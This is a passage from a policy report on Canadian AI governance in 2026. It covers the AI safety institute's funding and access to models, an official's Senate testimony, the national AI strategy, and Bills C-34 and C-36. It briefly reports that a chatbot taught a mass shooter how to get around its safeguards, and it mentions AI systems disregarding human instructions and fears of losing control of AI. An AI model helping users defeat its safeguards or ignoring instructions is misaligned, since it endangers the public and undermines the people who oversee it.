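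The "protocols" are OpenAI's procedures for flagging an account, reviewing it and calling the police, and an expert can assess them without testing a model. They were the right place to start, because OpenAI had spotted the danger and decided not to report it. But in September 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) described an American journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. That is a fault in how the model behaves, and CAISI could investigate it properly only by testing the model or studying the conversations. Solomon's April statement did not say that CAISI could do either.

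### Size, priorities and access

The original budget was about $10 million a year, a small sum for an institute that was supposed to fund academics, run government projects, test models and work with about ten foreign partners. The national AI strategy of June 2026 promised another $50 million to expand CAISI, including its research, model evaluations and monitoring of new risks, according to Blakes' *Canada’s AI for All Strategy*. This doubles the total commitment, but the effect on the annual budget depends on how many years the new money covers. The Logic called the strategy's support for safety research a "small boost." According to Baker McKenzie's *Canada Federal Government Releases Refreshed National AI Strategy*, the money is for "transparent evaluations." Publishing the results would fix the clearest weakness in CAISI's record.

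Critics disagreed from the start about what the Institute should study. Matthew da Mota and Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, wanted it to concentrate on global catastrophes, such as humans losing control of advanced AI. Carroll wanted it to focus on "real-world risk." Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that bias and disinformation needed urgent work, but that the Institute "can't ignore" existential risks.

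CAISI's stated mandate reflects most of this advice. It includes systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight," as well as fraud and impersonation, and Schaan's list for the senators covered both kinds of risk. But CAISI's budget is too small to pay for serious work on all of these risks, and it has published too little to show which ones it has put first. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs also asked for research on governance, such as who should decide whether a company may build a system with dangerous capabilities. CIFAR's sociotechnical grants partly meet that request, but they are a small part of the programme.

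Access to models is the most serious problem, and more money will not solve it. At the launch, a senior official told Hemmadi that the government had not decided whether to seek access before release. Eight developers had agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's institute test their models before release, but the institute had already had trouble getting access. The US institute had reached its own understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

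The OpenAI review shows that Canada can obtain information from a foreign company, but it took eight deaths, public outrage and a minister's threat to act. CAISI cannot count on that kind of pressure for routine testing, especially before a model is released, when there has been no scandal. A law could require companies to provide access. Without one, CAISI depends on what companies agree to provide and what its partners share.

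The government is trying to get more from those partners. On October 13, 2026, Canada and Britain renewed their 2024 partnership, promising regular exchanges on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models, with sensitive reports going through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) says the two countries are still "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, more than two years after the first agreement. In September, Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* that Solomon had also discussed a new international AI safety organization with his G7 counterparts.

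## Schaan's 2026 testimony and Canada's policy without a general AI law

Mark Carney's government did not revive AIDA, and in 2025 it consulted on a national AI strategy instead, through a 28-member task force and contributions from 11,300 Canadians. The tone also changed inside the public service. Dominic Rochon, the government's chief information officer, said officials realized in 2025 that their rules and warnings had left most public servants afraid to use AI. By spring 2026 the emphasis seemed to be shifting again. In May, Senator Donna Dasko told ISED officials that she had understood the government's focus to be innovation with less regulation but was now reading more about rules, according to the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2026). Schaan made his fullest recent statement on AI on February 25, 2026, two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

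### Two risks and four fears

Schaan and Rochon testified on the first panel of the Senate social affairs committee's new study of AI. Schaan's opening statement mostly listed investments, including $2 billion for computing infrastructure, and he said more in response to questions.

When Senator Sharon Burey asked about the greatest risks, Schaan named two. One was that the government would fail to earn the public's trust, so people would not use AI. The other was that Canada would fail to profit from AI despite having done much of the early research. He later sorted the public's fears into four groups: "losing their data, losing their jobs, losing their sovereignty and losing our world."

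Schaan wanted a modernized privacy law for data. On jobs, he predicted that AI's benefits would reach individual workers before they reached employers, and said policy would have to turn those gains into new kinds of valued work. Sovereignty took up more of the hearing. Senator Katherine Hay asked whether data that Amazon stores in Montréal would be safe if an American president ordered the company to hand it over. Schaan described two technical defences, which were putting a Canadian operator in charge of the cloud service and encrypting data so that nobody can read it without a key the customer holds. But he said he could not promise that all Canadian data would be safe.

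Schaan's phrase "losing our world" referred to the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) and of misaligned systems. He raised these unprompted, which is notable for a senior official. But he listed them among the "big barriers for Canadians" and asked how the government could "allay those concerns." That approach works for fears about data or jobs, where reassurance and protection can go together, but a catastrophe from misaligned AI would need to be prevented even if the public were not worried about it. Senator Dawn Arnold returned to the phrase, saying that people feared the loss of our world without knowing what it meant, but she then asked whether Canada had generative AI. Schaan talked about Cohere, the Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, and nobody pressed him on the larger danger.

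### Is AI ungoverned?

Schaan objected to descriptions of AI as "the great ungoverned." Canada's privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), already limits what companies may do with personal information. The financial regulator has guidance on AI, the transport regulator has its own rules, and the health regulator oversees AI in medical devices. He said Canada did not "yet" have a general AI statute, but it had "a number of effective controls."

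He was right that AI companies must obey the law like anyone else. His word "effective" is harder to defend, because in the same answer he said that PIPEDA needed modernizing to give it an effective enforcement regime. These laws also apply to particular kinds of data or particular industries, so they can leave gaps in how a general-purpose chatbot is regulated. For example, PIPEDA governs what happens to a user's messages, but it does not require the developer to test whether the chatbot encourages self-harm.

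### Rules before harm

Senator Chantal Petitclerc asked whether the government was taking precautions or merely reacting, as she thought it had with children and social media. Rochon warned that Canada would miss economic opportunities if its approach was too slow. Schaan said the government wanted rules that apply before harm occurs, because it is hard to start from scratch once a technology has hurt people.

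His main proposal was a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. Companies that neglected this duty towards users of their systems would be liable. He argued that officials cannot predict the next chatbot or kind of AI agent, so a law that lists forbidden products will always be late, while a duty of care would also cover new products.

Suppose a company releases a companion app that lonely teenagers talk to for hours. The company would have to consider in advance how the app might hurt its users and put safeguards in place, even if no statute mentioned companion apps. If it failed to do so and a child was harmed, it would be liable.

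The weakness is that nobody knows exactly what "reasonable" requires until a regulator or a court decides. A company might think an age check was enough and learn years later that it was not. Liability also usually applies only after someone has been hurt, so it prevents harm only if companies expect it to be expensive. Schaan did not say how large the penalties should be, or whether victims could sue or would have to rely on a regulator.

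Better evaluation would help with the first problem, because it shows companies which harms they should foresee. For example, Samir Chhabra, who holds Schaan's former post as director general at ISED, told the transport committee in May that CAISI had funded a studio at Mila, the Montréal AI institute, to study how chatbots affect children and whether their safeguards hold up in long conversations. He said some evidence suggests that the safeguards weaken. Once that is well established, a company will find it hard to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

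Schaan also wanted the government to design standards jointly with companies, so that rules could keep pace with the technology. Joint design is faster than legislating, but it gives the companies a say in the standards that would bind them.

### The senators ask for binding law

Several senators wanted something firmer. Marilou McPhedran asked which legally binding instruments protected Canadians and which ones they still needed. Schaan cited PIPEDA and the Criminal Code, then said people still needed the right to know when they are dealing with an automated system, to find out what personal information it used to make a decision about them, and to control the use of their likeness in deepfakes. These are sensible privacy rights, but none would have specified when OpenAI should call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Schaan said the government was looking at the Criminal Code and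 planned online harms legislation to address that.

Margo Greenwood, a senator from British Columbia, asked how the government would hold companies accountable. Schaan listed the laws under review. When she asked again and added a question about Indigenous data sovereignty, he answered only the added question.

Tracy Muggli then asked whether the committee should recommend new binding instruments. Rochon, whose own rules apply only within government, said he "would go so far as to say yes" to legislated guardrails. Schaan described two options, either one statute for all AI or separate rules for health, transport, finance and personal information. He told the senators, "I won't push you in one direction or another," and asked them to identify the problems that either approach would have to solve.

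In 2023 Schaan defended a general AI law because the government had a bill before Parliament. By 2026 it had no such bill, and as an official he could not promise one that cabinet had not approved. His neutrality in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of his own view.

Schaan said that Canada, the European Union, the United States and Australia had taken almost the same approach to regulation until the new American administration began to treat it as a burden. The EU had carried on regulating, while Canada was "in the middle of the pack," hoping to speed up its use of AI with more caution than the United States. That describes the government's intentions better than its laws, since the EU had a general AI act in force and Canada had only the older laws he had listed. In May, Chhabra had made a more precise comparison, saying that Canada's approach was becoming more like Britain's, which works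 through the rules for each sector. He left open the possibility of a general law to fill gaps.

In the last round of questions, McPhedran asked which department was working on legislation to protect Canadians: "Not policy, not principles, not guardrails, but legislation." Time ran out before Schaan could answer that round, and the chair asked for written replies.

### AI for All

The government published its strategy first, on June 4, 2026, when Carney and Solomon launched AI for All, which they built around trust, opportunity and Canadian control of the technology. Its main targets are for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from about 12%, and for 250,000 new jobs by 2031. The government also promised up to 90,000 placements for young people, free AI training for everyone and $700 million to help smaller companies pay for computing power.

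Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page strategy "very short on details," according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. Conservative Raquel Dancho calculated that the new money for CAISI was about 2% of the $2.3 billion the government had committed. She also complained that cybersecurity had no pillar of its own. Solomon replied that the defence industrial strategy covered it.

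On June 15, Solomon appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc Québécois liked the measures to promote AI but said that on oversight "there is nothing." He asked whether the minister intended to introduce a bill like AIDA, which was part 3 of Bill C-27.

Solomon said he wanted to be sure he was answering the right question, then listed targets for jobs and adoption. When Ste-Marie pressed him on protections, he pointed to two new bills, one on online safety and one on privacy, but never answered yes or no. Later, when Ste-Marie asked why the strategy did not discuss ethics in developing generative AI, Solomon mentioned the voluntary code. Schaan sat with Solomon but, according to the transcript, did not speak.

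### The Safe Social Media Act

Marc Miller, the culture minister, had introduced the first of those bills, Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10. It is the closest match to Schaan's duty of care. The Government of Canada (2026) announced it as a way to make social media and chatbot companies responsible for "addressing harm before it occurs." Schaan had told the senators that ISED was reviewing protections with the heritage, justice and public safety departments, but there is no public evidence that he worked on the bill.

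Large platforms and major chatbot services would have to write and follow a digital safety plan, which a new Digital Safety Commission would review. The bill would also ban social media accounts for children under 16, but a platform could get an exemption once the Commission approved its plan. Chatbot companies would have to intervene when a user is in crisis, and their chatbots could not pose as humans, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

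The definition of a chatbot is narrow. According to arcanistzed's summary in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the system must be available on a public website or app, hold conversations in ordinary language and be able to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini probably qualify. A talking toy might not, because a child uses it through a device, although the danger of a false friendship is at least as great. A model that a bank runs inside its own systems, which is the kind of product Cohere sells, would probably fall outside the definition too.

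Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, asked members to state in the bill that safety plans must deal with addictive design, recommendation systems, content moderation and safeguards for interactive features. Her request resembles the complaint that AIDA lacked detail.

### Bill C-36

Solomon tabled the privacy bill on June 15, shortly before he met the industry committee. It was the government's third attempt in six years to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026). Bill C-36 would recognize privacy as a fundamental right, let people demand the deletion of their data and treat children's information as sensitive. Companies would also have to disclose their use of automated decision systems, and Solomon gave decisions about mortgages and jobs as examples.

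These provisions cover much of what Schaan had told the senators was missing. But the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) argued that several of them restate protections already in Canadian law, and that the bill fails to address well-documented harms from AI.

The new digital regulator would also take over oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner. OpenMedia's campaign page, *Fix Bill C-36*, objects that cabinet would appoint the regulator and that it would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. Critics made the same objection to AIDA's Commissioner. A separate commission would be more independent than an official inside ISED, but less independent than the Privacy Commissioner.

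Solomon promised "a regulator with teeth" and fines in the billions, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (2026). The privacy bill's ceilings are the same as Bill C-27's. At 3% of global revenue, a fine reaches $1 billion only if a company's annual revenue exceeds about $33 billion, so few companies other than the largest technology companies could face fines of that size. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, estimated that the act would not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

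### What the two bills leave out

Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* confirms that Bill C-36 contains no AI-specific law like AIDA. Together, the two bills address some of the same issues.

| Use of AI | AIDA with the 2023 amendments | Bills C-34 and C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbots | Risk assessment, testing and an outside check before release | Safety plan, crisis duties, no posing as human |
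| Social media ranking | Duties for high-impact systems | Safety plan |
| Software that ranks job applicants or borrowers | Vendor and user must look for and reduce bias | Disclosure of automated decisions |
| Private systems for police, courts and hospitals | Duties for high-impact systems | No dedicated duties |
| General-purpose models sold to businesses | Risk assessment, testing and an outside check before release | No dedicated duties |

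The new approach may well be stronger for children who use chatbots, because it names specific dangers and provides a dedicated regulator. Borrowers could also benefit, since Bill C-36 would make disclosure part of privacy law. But a disclosed decision can still be unfair, and neither new bill replaces AIDA's duty to look for bias.

Job applicants may gain less than Solomon suggested. PIPEDA protects applicants' information only at federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines. If the new act keeps that limit, it won't cover most hiring in Canada.

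The largest gap concerns the fear that Schaan put last. Neither bill would require a developer to test an advanced model for dangerous capabilities or a tendency to act against its instructions before selling it to businesses. Canada is relying on research and advice to address those risks. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems disregarding human instructions, Solomon said Canada was investing $150 million in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). Carney had also spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. When a reporter asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon first pointed to the domestic bills.

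### The position in December 2026

On October 2, Carney named a 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on the strategy and on safety. Its members include Bengio, the AI researcher Sanja Fidler and the venture capitalist Jordan Jacobs, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council*. The council can press for a general AI law, but its role is advisory, and some members invest in or run companies that such a law would regulate.

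Canada joined an AI safety declaration in November. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quoted a critic who said anyone wondering how well voluntary standards work should "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge."

Bill C-34 was before the House heritage committee on December 5, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Miller says he is open to changes. Bill C-34 will probably pass in some form because the Liberals now have a majority, which they lacked when Bill C-27 stalled. It also doesn't have to wait behind a privacy act, as AIDA did. The current privacy bill, C-36, was still at second reading in late August, and any progress since then is unconfirmed.

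Provinces have begun to act on their own. In November, Saskatchewan introduced a bill on deceptive AI content that would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances. *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the province calls it the first such framework in Canada. If other provinces follow with different rules, companies may face a patchwork that a single federal law could have limited. The federal government has not announced a successor to AIDA.
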